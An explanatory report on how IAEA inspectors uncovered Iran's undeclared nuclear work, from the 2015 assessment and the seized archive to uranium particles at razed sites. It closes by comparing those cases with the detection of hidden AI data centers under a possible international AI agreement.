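# Iran's undeclared nuclear sites and the detection of hidden AI projects

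## What did inspectors conclude in 2015, and what did the seized archive change?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programs. From 2002 it became increasingly concerned that Iran had secretly worked on nuclear weapons. In December 2015 the agency delivered its final assessment, and its governing board closed the inquiry. A little over two years later, Israeli agents took a large archive of weapons documents from a warehouse in Tehran that described a much more advanced project than the one the inspectors had pieced together. The case is relevant to proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence because the parties would similarly need to find large data centers or training runs that someone had chosen not to report.

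### Safeguards and their limits

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which Iran ratified in 1970, five states may have nuclear weapons and all other parties promise not to acquire them. Those other parties must accept safeguards, which are the accounting, inspections and monitoring the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Each state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and inspectors then visit to take measurements and compare them with the declaration. An undeclared site is a place where the state had nuclear material or did related work, and which it left out of its declaration in breach of its duty to report.

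Iran's 1974 safeguards agreement gave inspectors weak tools for looking beyond the sites Iran had declared. They could ask for a "special inspection" of an undeclared place, but the agreement set no deadline for letting them in. *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019), a monograph from FDD, a Washington research group critical of the later nuclear deal, notes that the IAEA had used that power only twice, in Romania in 1992 and in North Korea in 1993. Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the agency from 1997 to 2009, likened the agency to "a beat cop with a blindfold" when a government chose to hide things.

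The IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997 in response to failures in Iraq and elsewhere. A state that adopts it must supply more information and admit inspectors at 24 hours' notice, including to places it has not declared, in visits called "complementary access". If years of this work find nothing wrong, the agency can issue a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, and provisionally from January 2016 to February 2021, according to the IAEA (2025). The agency lacked the protocol's powers during the ten years in between, when it was pressing Iran hardest about weapons work.

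### Why the inquiry had a deadline

In November 2011 the IAEA set out its evidence of weapons-related work in Iran under twelve headings and judged the information credible overall. Iran rejected it. Ten rounds of talks in 2012 and 2013 produced no agreement on a procedure for settling the questions, according to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

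The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), the nuclear deal reached that July between Iran and the E3/EU+3, ended the deadlock. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and closer monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The E3/EU+3 consisted of China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union. One paragraph of the deal set out how to settle questions about Iran's past nuclear work. Iran had until 15 October to complete its part of a "road-map" agreed with the IAEA, and the agency's director general had until 15 December to deliver a final assessment. The six powers would then propose a resolution to the IAEA's Board of Governors "with a view to closing the issue".

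In November 2015, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council warned that Iran could not implement the deal while the file on its alleged weapons work stayed open, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work*. The powers wanted the limits on uranium enrichment to begin. So the timetable required Iran and the inspectors to take a series of steps, but it did not make sanctions relief depend on whether Iran's answers were true or complete.

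### What the inspectors found

The IAEA's assessment of 2 December 2015 (GOV/2015/68) covers the same twelve areas as the 2011 evidence: how Iran managed the work, procurement, nuclear material, bomb components, detonators, initiation of high explosives, implosion tests, computer modeling, the neutron source that starts the chain reaction, preparations for a nuclear test, fitting a warhead to the Shahab 3 missile, and the fuzing and firing system. The agency used intelligence from member states, its own inspections, satellite imagery it bought, and what Iran told it. It relied most on member states in the areas furthest from nuclear material, where its inspectors had little evidence of their own. It had received no new information on procurement, test preparations or fuzing since 2011.

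According to the IAEA's information, the work began in the late 1980s at a Physics Research Centre. By the early 2000s it had become the AMAD Plan, an organized weapons project under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Iran halted the plan in late 2003, recorded the results, and cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces to leave little trace of what had been done there. In August 2015 Iran denied that the AMAD Plan had existed as part of a weapons program, but in later meetings it confirmed much of what the agency knew about the organizations involved.

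Some of Iran's other answers proved unreliable when inspectors checked them. Iran had developed exploding-bridgewire detonators, which fire within a millionth of a second of one another and so suit an implosion bomb. It said it had developed them for safety, and in 2014 it listed five explosives accidents that it said had prompted the work. The inspectors found that the accidents did not fit the dates and had no connection with the detonator program. In October 2015 Iran provided a second list of six accidents, at least one of which did not appear to involve a detonator. The agency still concluded only that the detonators were relevant to a nuclear device, because they also have civilian and conventional military uses.

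The agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 on a range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device, and that some activities took place afterwards without coordination. None of the work had advanced beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain technical skills, and the agency had no credible indications of any such work after 2009. It had also found no indications of an undeclared fuel cycle, meaning a hidden chain of plants for making nuclear material, beyond what Iran had already admitted. There were reports that the AMAD Plan had some kilograms of uranium metal, but the agency judged that any such quantity would lie within the uncertainties of its own accounting.

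In the Belfer Center's *Belfer Experts Comment on New IAEA report on Iran's nuclear program*, Trevor Findlay noted that "no indications" is a standard formula. It means that the agency has no evidence of an activity, which may still have taken place. Gary Samore, in the same collection, said the line about 2009 could mean either that the work had stopped or that nobody was detecting it any longer.

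### Parchin

The military complex at Parchin, which inspectors eventually entered, shows how delay can affect an inspection. Member states had given the IAEA information, including satellite images, indicating that Iran installed a large cylinder there in 2000 and then put up a building around it. The cylinder matched an explosives chamber in the publications of a foreign weapons expert who had been in Iran from 1996 to 2001. Such a chamber could contain the blast of up to 70 kilograms of high explosive. It would have suited hydrodynamic tests, in which engineers compress a dummy bomb core with explosives and measure whether the shock arrives evenly.

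The agency first asked for access in February 2012. Over the following years, satellite images showed Iran shrouding the building, removing or refurbishing its outer walls and replacing part of the roof, while large amounts of liquid ran off it. Iran also demolished five other structures at the location and scraped the ground over a wide area. The director general entered the building on 20 September 2015. It contained no chamber, but it had signs of recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section and an incomplete ventilation system.

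Iran said that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. Environmental sampling, which tests swipes or soil for microscopic traces, found none of the explosive compounds or precursors that long storage would have left. Alone, this absence is weaker evidence than it seems, since a renovation thorough enough to remove uranium might also remove chemical residues. But new satellite images also supported the claim that the cylinder was there in 2000, and the agency concluded that its evidence did not support Iran's account. The samples contained two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed, but the agency said in a footnote that two were too few to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material. It concluded that Iran's work at the location had "seriously undermined" verification.

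Graham Allison complained in the Belfer Center collection that the IAEA had let Iranians take the samples themselves. The agency said it had made sure the samples came from the right place and had kept control of them afterwards.

### The dispute over closing the file

On 15 December 2015 the 35-member Board resolved unanimously that completion of the road-map "closes the Board's consideration of this item". The United States Institute of Peace's compilation *UN Closes File on Iran's Past Nuclear Work* (2015) reproduces the resolution and the reactions to it.

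William Tobey, a former US nonproliferation official, made the fullest case in the Belfer Center collection against closing the investigation. He argued that safeguards depend on a complete and correct declaration, and that Iran's was neither. In his view, inspectors who did not understand the old program could not be confident of noticing its revival, and they did not even know where the Parchin chamber had gone. He also feared that the next state under investigation could point out that Iran had obtained relief through token cooperation.

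The negotiating powers put future monitoring first. Secretary of State John Kerry said that closure would not stop the IAEA from investigating any new suspicion, and that the deal left the agency much better placed to do so because it brought the Additional Protocol back into use. In *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* (2015), Amano conceded that the agency could not "reconstruct all the details", but said it had clarified enough to assess the whole picture. Matthew Bunn of Harvard wanted the Board to move on to implementing the deal and to state plainly that the agency would have to pursue any new information.

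Kerry and Bunn were right that the resolution left the agency's legal powers intact, but closing the matter caused problems in practice. President Hassan Rouhani told Iranians that the IAEA and its Board had admitted that Iran never strayed from its peaceful path, which was nearly the opposite of what the agency had found. According to *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019), a report by a six-person team from Harvard's Belfer Center, some member states responded to new evidence by arguing that the 2015 assessment had settled the matter and that the agency should not pursue it. The team considered that argument a misreading.

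### The archive

On the night of 31 January 2018, agents of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, stole the new evidence from an unremarkable warehouse in the Shorabad district of Tehran, cutting open the safes inside with torches. They left after six and a half hours with about 55,000 pages and 183 discs, which held some 55,000 more files. According to FDD, Israel had been watching since early 2016 as Iran gathered the papers from sites around the country. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced the haul on 30 April 2018. Israeli officials told the Harvard team that they had taken about a fifth of the archive, but FDD gives the Israeli estimate as 20 to 50 percent.

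Arnold and colleagues went to Israel for a briefing in January 2019 and came back with an account that differed from the IAEA's on most of the important points.

| | IAEA, December 2015 | Archive, as Israel presented it to Arnold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device | A decision to build five weapons and carry out an underground test |
| Progress by late 2003 | Feasibility and scientific studies, some technical skills | A finished weapon design and preparations for manufacture |
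| Work after 2003 | Some, without coordination; no credible indications after 2009 | Coordinated work on technical gaps, partly open and partly covert; almost no documents after the mid-2000s |
| Uranium components | Preparatory work without nuclear material | Casting and machining trials with tungsten; a production plant under construction |
| Foreign help | One weapons expert and a black-market network | More than a dozen experts and several foreign weapon designs |

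Iran appears to have decided in the late 1990s to build nuclear weapons. One document indicates that the decision was approved by a committee whose members then included President Mohammad Khatami and Rouhani, the secretary of the Security Council. This counts against the theory that technicians or the Revolutionary Guards had acted without the government's approval. Each weapon was to yield 10 kilotons. Iran was choosing locations for the test and had set aside a budget for buying highly enriched uranium abroad, though the team did not learn from whom. In 2003 Iran still lacked the nuclear material itself, because it had hardly any centrifuges running.

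The team said flatly that the IAEA was wrong to describe the work as feasibility studies. Richard Nephew, a former US official, accepts that the documents go further than the agency did, but in *The Imminent Iran Nuclear Crisis, Atomic Archive and Path Forward* (2019) he attributes part of the difference to the terse diplomatic language of international organizations. That may explain why the agency said little about Iran's aims, but it hardly explains why it described work that included a factory as feasibility studies.

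At Parchin, Iran had dug a tunnel complex for casting and machining uranium metal into weapon parts. It had bought the equipment but had not installed it when the order to stop came. Israeli officials told Arnold and colleagues that Israel and the United States had both known about a tunnel but had not identified it as nuclear. A major facility therefore went unrecognized for nearly two decades, even though several intelligence services were watching Iran closely. Iran's use of tungsten in trials, as a substitute for uranium in casting and machining, also helped hide the work. The team interpreted this as a precaution against leaving detectable uranium contamination.

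Israeli officials also reported signs in the archive that Iran had penetrated the IAEA and sometimes knew beforehand what inspectors would ask or where they wanted to go. The alleged advance warnings of inspections date from before 2003, according to Kindler's *NTI Seminar*, an account of a talk by two members of the team.

The inspectors' record was better on nuclear material. The team judged that national intelligence and the IAEA had together uncovered nearly all of Iran's efforts to produce it. The worst gaps were in weapon design and in facilities that had not yet received uranium, where inspectors have the least to measure under safeguards.

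The team could not determine where the AMAD Plan had tested its own centrifuges, or why Iran would build a production plant for uranium parts without first doing serious work on real uranium. Above all, it could not determine what Iran had intended or done since the halt. The papers describe how officials split the remaining work in 2003 into overt projects that had a civilian explanation and covert ones that had none, but they largely end a few years later.

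### How far to trust it

Israel opposed the nuclear deal and chose what its visitors saw. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that they saw only a selection of the archive, mostly copies. They had no authentication experts or Farsi speakers among them, so they relied on their hosts' translations. They also could not rule out that other files in the archive contained innocent explanations. Iran denies that the archive is genuine, and its UN mission called it "laughably absurd" to suppose that the country would leave sensitive papers in "some random warehouse".

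The volume of the material, its detail and its fit with earlier evidence are all evidence against forgery. For example, the team saw photographs of the Parchin chamber, and the IAEA had independently bought satellite images that support the presence of a large cylinder there in 2000. Agreement with the 2011 evidence is weaker support, because much of that evidence came from member states that the IAEA does not name, and Israel could have been among them. Governments with their own sources are better able to judge the files. Israel gave full copies to the United States, Britain, France and the IAEA, and FDD reports that American and British intelligence officials consider the files genuine.

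The IAEA's own work has since brought it closer to the archive's account. It found uranium particles at undeclared sites in 2019 and 2020, and in May 2025 it concluded that Iran had run an "undeclared structured nuclear program" until the early 2000s and that some of the activities used undeclared nuclear material, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). These findings do not authenticate any particular page of the archive, but the evidence for the program's existence and broad shape no longer comes only from Israel. Finer points, such as how complete the weapon design was, still depend heavily on Israel's reading of documents that few outsiders have examined.

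### Did keeping the archive break the deal?

Netanyahu argued that Iran was keeping the files so that it could build nuclear weapons at a time of its choosing. FDD argued that keeping them was inconsistent with Iran's pledge in the deal that it would under no circumstances "seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* suggested more cautiously that Iran may have kept files and staff at least partly to preserve its expertise in case it later decided to pursue nuclear weapons.

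Federica Mogherini, the EU's foreign policy chief, said in *Response by High Representative Mogherini Regarding Israeli Prime Minister Netanyahu's Presentation* (2018) that Netanyahu had not questioned Iran's compliance with its commitments after 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) also described Iran as having complied with the deal. Nephew adds that the archive did not change the deal's central calculation. The negotiators had assumed that Iran would need no time to turn nuclear material into a weapon, so they had based the one-year warning period entirely on the time needed to produce the material.

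The main text slightly favors the second view. In it, Iran promised not to seek nuclear weapons or engage in activities that could contribute to developing one. Keeping old records is evidence that Iran wanted to preserve the option, but it is hard to call that such an activity. Iran's conduct toward the inspectors is the more serious charge. If the archive is genuine, Iran denied the AMAD Plan to the IAEA in August 2015 while it still held the plan's papers, and the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal obliged it to cooperate fully. Yet under the road-map Iran had to provide answers by certain dates, and the Board accepted that it had met them.

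Possessing undeclared uranium, however, would violate Iran's safeguards agreement regardless of what happened to the nuclear deal. Israeli officials told Arnold and colleagues that the archive contained evidence of such uranium, but did not show it to them.

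## How were the undeclared sites found after Iran had cleaned them?

Inspectors knew from intelligence where to look, and dust that Iran had failed to remove showed that uranium had been there. In 2019 and 2020 the IAEA entered three undeclared sites, Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, and found man-made uranium particles at each, although Iran had emptied, demolished or scraped parts of them. Iran had razed a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, so thoroughly that the agency saw no value in going back.

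### From a lead to a visit

The IAEA does not name the governments that supply it with intelligence, but Iran's mission in Vienna complained in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that the agency's main findings on the sites came entirely from Israel. That is an overstatement, since the agency also had its own samples and satellite images, but Israel probably did supply most of the first leads. It had given the agency a full copy of the seized archive, and in September 2018 Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran was keeping nuclear equipment in a warehouse in Tehran's Turquzabad district.

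Inspectors took samples at Turquzabad in February 2019, about five months after that speech. The agency had seen scraping and landscaping there in commercial satellite images from early November 2018, according to the IAEA's February 2025 quarterly report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*.

Access to Varamin and Marivan took longer. In 2019 the agency used its rights under the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol to send Iran questions about possible undeclared material. The agency says it included the detailed information behind the questions, which Iran denies. Iran refused to open the two sites, and in June 2020 the Board called on it to do so. Iran agreed to give access in a joint statement with the agency on 26 August 2020. It still maintains that the request had no legal basis, because the agency had not given sufficient reasons, and that it let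 inspectors in as a gesture of good faith. Six months after the statement, Iran stopped applying the protocol.

Iran hastily razed the support area at Marivan after the IAEA first asked to visit in 2019, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). Albright and Burkhard work at the Institute for Science and International Security, which has tracked Iran's program for decades, and Stricker works at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. When inspectors visited in 2020, they could not enter the control bunker at the nearby test area, and Iran later demolished the bunker. Iran says scavengers pulled down an abandoned building for its iron.

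### Why particles survive a clean-up

Milling uranium ore, machining the metal or handling the powder releases dust. The grains that inspectors look for are often about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. A grain of uranium oxide that size weighs about six trillionths of a gram, so one spilled gram could yield more than a hundred billion of them. A clean-up that removed all but a millionth of those grains would still leave over 100,000 in cracks, drains, ventilation ducts and soil. Waiting does not help either, because uranium oxide hardly dissolves in water and the main isotope, uranium-238, has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years. Removing the buildings and the topsoil works much better, as Iran showed at Lavisan-Shian.

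Inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths or collect soil, then send the samples to specialized laboratories. Analysts pick out the uranium grains and measure them with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that separates atoms by mass. Even a one-micrometre grain contains about ten billion uranium atoms, enough to measure the proportions of the main isotopes.

Those proportions are nearly the same in uranium from any mine, with about 0.7 percent uranium-235 and almost all the rest uranium-238. A larger share of uranium-235 means that someone enriched the material, while a smaller share means that the uranium is depleted, usually because it was left over from enrichment. Uranium-236 is practically absent from nature and forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron in a reactor. If a grain contains a detectable amount, at least some of its uranium has probably been through a reactor.

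Processing uranium without enriching it leaves its isotope ratios unchanged, so analysts also examine a grain's chemistry and shape to tell processed natural uranium from ore. Uranium in ore is mixed with other minerals and with the elements it has decayed into over millions of years. Processing removes most of these and leaves a fairly pure oxide, fluoride or metal. The IAEA describes such grains as natural uranium "of anthropogenic origin", meaning that people made them. Analysts can establish from a sample that processed uranium reached a place, but not who brought it or where the rest went.

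### The four sites

The table combines the agency's February 2025 report with Albright and colleagues' account. The last column shows the time from the end of the activity.

| Site | What the IAEA concluded Iran did there | Activity ended | Inspectors entered | What they found | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Drilled and processed natural uranium metal for neutron sources | 2003 | June 2004 | Nothing useful; the agency's conclusion came in January 2022 | About 1 year to entry, 18 to the conclusion |
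| Varamin | Ran a pilot plant that milled ore and converted uranium | 2003 | August 2020 | Man-made uranium particles consistent with conversion | 16 to 17 years |
| Marivan | Tested explosives and shielding for neutron detectors | 2003 | August 2020 | Man-made particles, including depleted uranium | About 17 years |
| Turquzabad | Stored nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both | 2018 | February 2019 | Natural, low-enriched and slightly depleted uranium particles | Months, but about 10 years after storage began |

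Inspectors entered Lavisan-Shian about a year after the work there stopped, far sooner than at Varamin or Marivan, but they learned the least. Albright's institute had published satellite images of the demolition, and the agency used them to request access. By June 2004 nothing worth sampling was left, and Iran would not let inspectors examine the rubble it had hauled away. Iran says the city demolished the site after taking the land for an expressway. At Varamin, Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004, but samples taken 16 years later still contained uranium. How thoroughly Iran cleared a site seems to have affected what inspectors found more than how long they had to wait.

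The agency concluded that shipping containers from the Varamin plant eventually went to Turquzabad. The Jerusalem Post reported that when Iran closed the plant, its operators sorted the equipment and material into 13 containers, five of which they considered essential. One of the five had the highest level of contamination and held small cylinders for uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich. The containers cannot account for everything found at Turquzabad, because the work at Varamin does not explain the enriched and depleted uranium particles there. Some of the enriched particles also contained uranium-236.

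The Turquzabad store existed throughout the IAEA's 2011–15 inquiry and for two more years under the nuclear deal. From January 2016 inspectors could have requested entry under the Additional Protocol. The agency later used satellite images to trace containers moving in and out from 2010 to 2018, but the images and the right of access were not much use until someone identified the place. By the time inspectors arrived, the contents were gone. The agency believes that Iran dismantled some containers on the spot and moved others intact in 2018 to a location the agency does not know. Iran says that it dismantled all of them at Turquzabad. In August 2023 it promised details of where the pieces went, but it had not supplied them by February 2025.

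### The assessment of May 2025

In November 2024 the IAEA's Board asked for a full assessment of the possible presence or use of undeclared nuclear material in Iran. The agency responded on 31 May 2025 with *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), which drew on all the safeguards-relevant information the agency had. Two of the report's conclusions cover different sets of sites.

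The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin, Marivan and possibly other locations belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme". Turquzabad is not on the list because storage there began around 2009, after the program had ended, although the agency believes the goods stored there came from the program.

The agency also concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and nuclear-related activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. This conclusion does not cover Marivan. The agency believes that Iran planned to use nuclear material in experiments there, but has no information that Iran carried out the planned test.

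The assessment is narrower than the one from 2015, which covered a dozen areas of suspected weapons work, but it gives more detail on neutron sources and the tests at Marivan. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency concluded that Iran had used natural uranium at Lavisan-Shian in 2003 to make explosively driven neutron sources. Such a source sits at the center of a bomb and releases neutrons when the shock wave reaches it. Iran built the sources into scaled-down implosion systems and detonated the systems. At Marivan it carried out four tests with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems and was preparing a "cold test", in which engineers detonate a complete device with a core of natural or depleted uranium, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion. The evidence from both sites included neutron detectors in the same kind of housing.

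Albright and colleagues criticize the agency for stopping there. The agency did not name the AMAD Plan, and it examined four sites in detail although the archive describes roughly 15 other major ones. However, the agency said it had no credible indications that Iran was currently running an undeclared program of this kind, and Iran quotes this prominently in its reply.

### Why "no longer outstanding" does not mean "resolved"

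The IAEA had already stopped pursuing two of the sites by then. In January 2022 it told Iran that Lavisan-Shian was "no longer outstanding at this stage". It judged that further effort was unlikely to achieve anything because Iran was providing too little information, the site had been levelled and too much time had passed. In 2023 it used the same phrase for Marivan after Iran offered a possible explanation for the depleted uranium. In both cases the agency still held that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear-related work.

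The phrase therefore describes the state of the inquiry. At Lavisan-Shian the agency gave up partly because Iran had destroyed the evidence, so a state can sometimes get the agency to stop pursuing a question through the same conduct that raised it. Iran treats both files as closed and accuses the agency of repackaging them.

The IAEA did resolve its questions about an undeclared site in Syria, but that took 19 years and a change of government. Israel bombed the site in 2007. After the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in late 2024, its successor gave the agency information and access. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in September 2026 the agency confirmed the site had been a reactor under construction. The agency also confirmed that about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal were at a connected location, and said its questions were resolved.

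### The missing uranium metal

The inspectors looked for uranium at a specific place, Turquzabad. In another part of the investigation, they had to work out where uranium missing from Iran's accounts had gone.

Between 1995 and 2000, Iran carried out undeclared experiments at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran, some of them to produce uranium metal. It declared the resulting metal and waste in 2003 and 2004. When inspectors checked the material in 2011, they found a discrepancy of several kilograms. In 2014 the agency judged that this was within the uncertainty of its measurements and accounts, and it maintained that judgment in 2015 despite reports that the AMAD Plan had uranium metal.

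The gap reappeared when Iran dissolved the material at its conversion plant in Isfahan. In March 2022 inspectors verified the dissolution of 302.7 kilograms of natural uranium, and the total did not match Iran's declaration. Uranium is spread unevenly through solid waste, which makes it hard to measure, whereas a sample from a well-mixed solution represents the whole batch. Better measurement is probably part of why the agency could no longer attribute the gap to error.

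In February 2024, Iran submitted corrected accounts that removed the discrepancy at Isfahan by listing less uranium in the laboratory's waste than Iran had originally declared. This left the difference unexplained at the laboratory. In May the agency told Iran that measurement error could not account for the difference, and by September it had raised its estimate of the missing amount. Iran replied in October that the evaluation was wrong and that the Isfahan accounts should be revised again, but the agency refused to reopen them.

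In May 2025 the IAEA connected the shortfall to weapons work. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency concluded that the metal Iran had drilled at Lavisan-Shian came from about 10 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal made at the laboratory. It could not determine whether Iran had used up the metal, mixed it with declared material or still had it outside safeguards.

Ten kilograms of natural uranium contains about 70 grams of uranium-235, far too little for a bomb but ample for making and testing neutron sources. Material accountancy, which compares recorded amounts with measured ones, eventually exposed the shortfall, 13 years after the first sign. For much of that time the agency also had intelligence pointing the same way, but each clue was weak enough to set aside by itself.

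### Iran's reply

Iran denies ever having had undeclared nuclear material or activities. In its reply of June 2025, it attributed the particles at Varamin and Turquzabad to sabotage and said it had shown a senior IAEA official evidence of this on 28 May. It said Israel had fabricated the documents and photographs behind the allegations. It also said that Varamin had extracted sodium sulphate until 2004, that Turquzabad was a district of warehouses and scrap yards, and that the Marivan bunker was a former mine where workers disposed of old munitions.

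Sabotage is possible in principle, because someone could scatter uranium dust at a site to incriminate its owner. But it would have to explain why there were several kinds of uranium at Turquzabad, including particles that Iran says were enriched to as much as 18 percent, and why, as the IAEA reported, some of the particles matched uranium from the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory. Iran objects that the agency never showed it that comparison, which is a fair complaint if true. In June 2023 Iran said that it had "exhausted all its efforts" to discover the particles' origin. In February 2025 the IAEA said that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for them and had not said where the material or contaminated equipment was now.

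Iran argues that nothing can be missing from the laboratory because the material there had been under IAEA seal since 2003. But the dispute is over whether the original declaration was complete, and a seal can only show that nobody has removed material since inspectors attached it.

Iran also stresses that the agency has found no diversion of nuclear material to weapons. This was correct for declared material, which the IAEA concluded had remained in peaceful use in 2024. The agency had inspected Iran heavily to reach that conclusion. Of the 682 inspections that year in the 32 states with comparable agreements and no Additional Protocol in force, 493 were in Iran. But the inspections in Iran took place at declared facilities, so they could offer little assurance about places Iran had not declared.

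Finally, Iran says the Board settled all these matters in 2015. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on Pragmatic Diplomacy* calls this argument unconvincing, because the agency must still account for nuclear material, including material from the past.

The May 2025 assessment also reported that the agency had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained highly confidential IAEA documents, including questions that inspectors intended to ask, according to Albright and colleagues. A state that knows the questions in advance can prepare its answers and its sites. The agency did not explain how Iran got the documents, but the finding supports part of what Israeli officials had said about the archive.

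### From the non-compliance finding to November 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. In its resolution, the Board said Iran's claim to have declared everything was inconsistent with the agency's findings (IAEA, 2025). Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined the campaign, which lasted 12 days. The order of events does not show that the Board's decision prompted the attack.

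The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed facilities since. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on a process for resuming safeguards at those facilities. After the Board passed another resolution that November, Iran's foreign minister declared the Cairo agreement terminated, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The agency says Iran's safeguards agreement still requires it to report on the damaged facilities and their nuclear material (IAEA, 2026).

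A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In September the IAEA Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

By November 2026 the agency had gone almost a year and a half without being able to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. Its only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors from returning. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the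 interruption confused the victim with the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026).

In a confidential report quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency said it did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran did declare, or whether the plant contained nuclear material. Iran told the agency about the new plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency also had no plans of the plant, because since 2021 Iran had refused to follow a rule requiring it to submit design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex that was among the targets.

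## Could a hidden data center escape detection as Iran's sites did?

A large AI data center would be harder to hide than Iran's sites while it was running, but easier to clean up afterwards. No international agreement limits AI development yet, though several proposals would cap the size of training runs and require monitoring of every large collection of AI chips. A party could try to evade such rules by building a hidden data center, which is a large, undeclared AI computing site. Researchers measure the capacity of these sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

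### What gives each kind of site away

The table compares Iran's sites with a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that such a cluster would need about 150 megawatts. Its floor area in the table is ten times the figure in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) for a site with a tenth of the capacity.

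| | Iran's undeclared sites | Hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A few buildings, or a yard of shipping containers | About 20,000 square metres |
| Power | Little | About 150 megawatts, day and night |
| Heat | Little | Nearly all of that power, released through large cooling equipment |
| Construction | Workshops and sheds like many others | Heavy electrical and cooling equipment |
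| Specialized suppliers | A black-market network and foreign experts | One dominant chip manufacturer and three makers of the memory the chips need |
| After removal | Uranium particles that last for decades | Empty halls, with no known trace of what the chips computed |

Iran's sites attracted little attention while they were in use, but uranium particles at Varamin still revealed the work there 16 years after it ended. A data center is easier to notice while it is running but leaves less evidence afterward. After the owner removed the chips, inspectors might still find cabling and cooling equipment far too large for an ordinary building. That would suggest someone had run computers there, but not whether they had trained a banned model, and the owner could have copied the model elsewhere. A lead that arrived years late would therefore be much less useful than it was in Iran.

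Unlike a running data center, chips that nobody has switched on draw no power and give off no heat, so satellites and power meters are of little use in finding them. A stockpile in a warehouse would resemble Turquzabad, where Iran kept its containers for nearly a decade before inspectors arrived. To find it, inspectors would need an informant or a record of where the chips had gone.

### Finding the building

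Cooling equipment is the best sign of a data center in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but it has cooling towers or chillers that normally serve much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. The chillers for 1,000 H100-equivalents look like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit into a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

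These calculations agree with a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, in which an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four misses are too few to establish a firm limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But their calculations assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, they think inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

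Infrared images can add evidence of waste heat. The commercial satellite HotSat-2 takes them day and night at 3.5-metre resolution. Electricity records can also help, because a data center draws a high and nearly constant load, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have flat loads, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. Inspectors would also need to get the records from the utility, which a cheating government may control.

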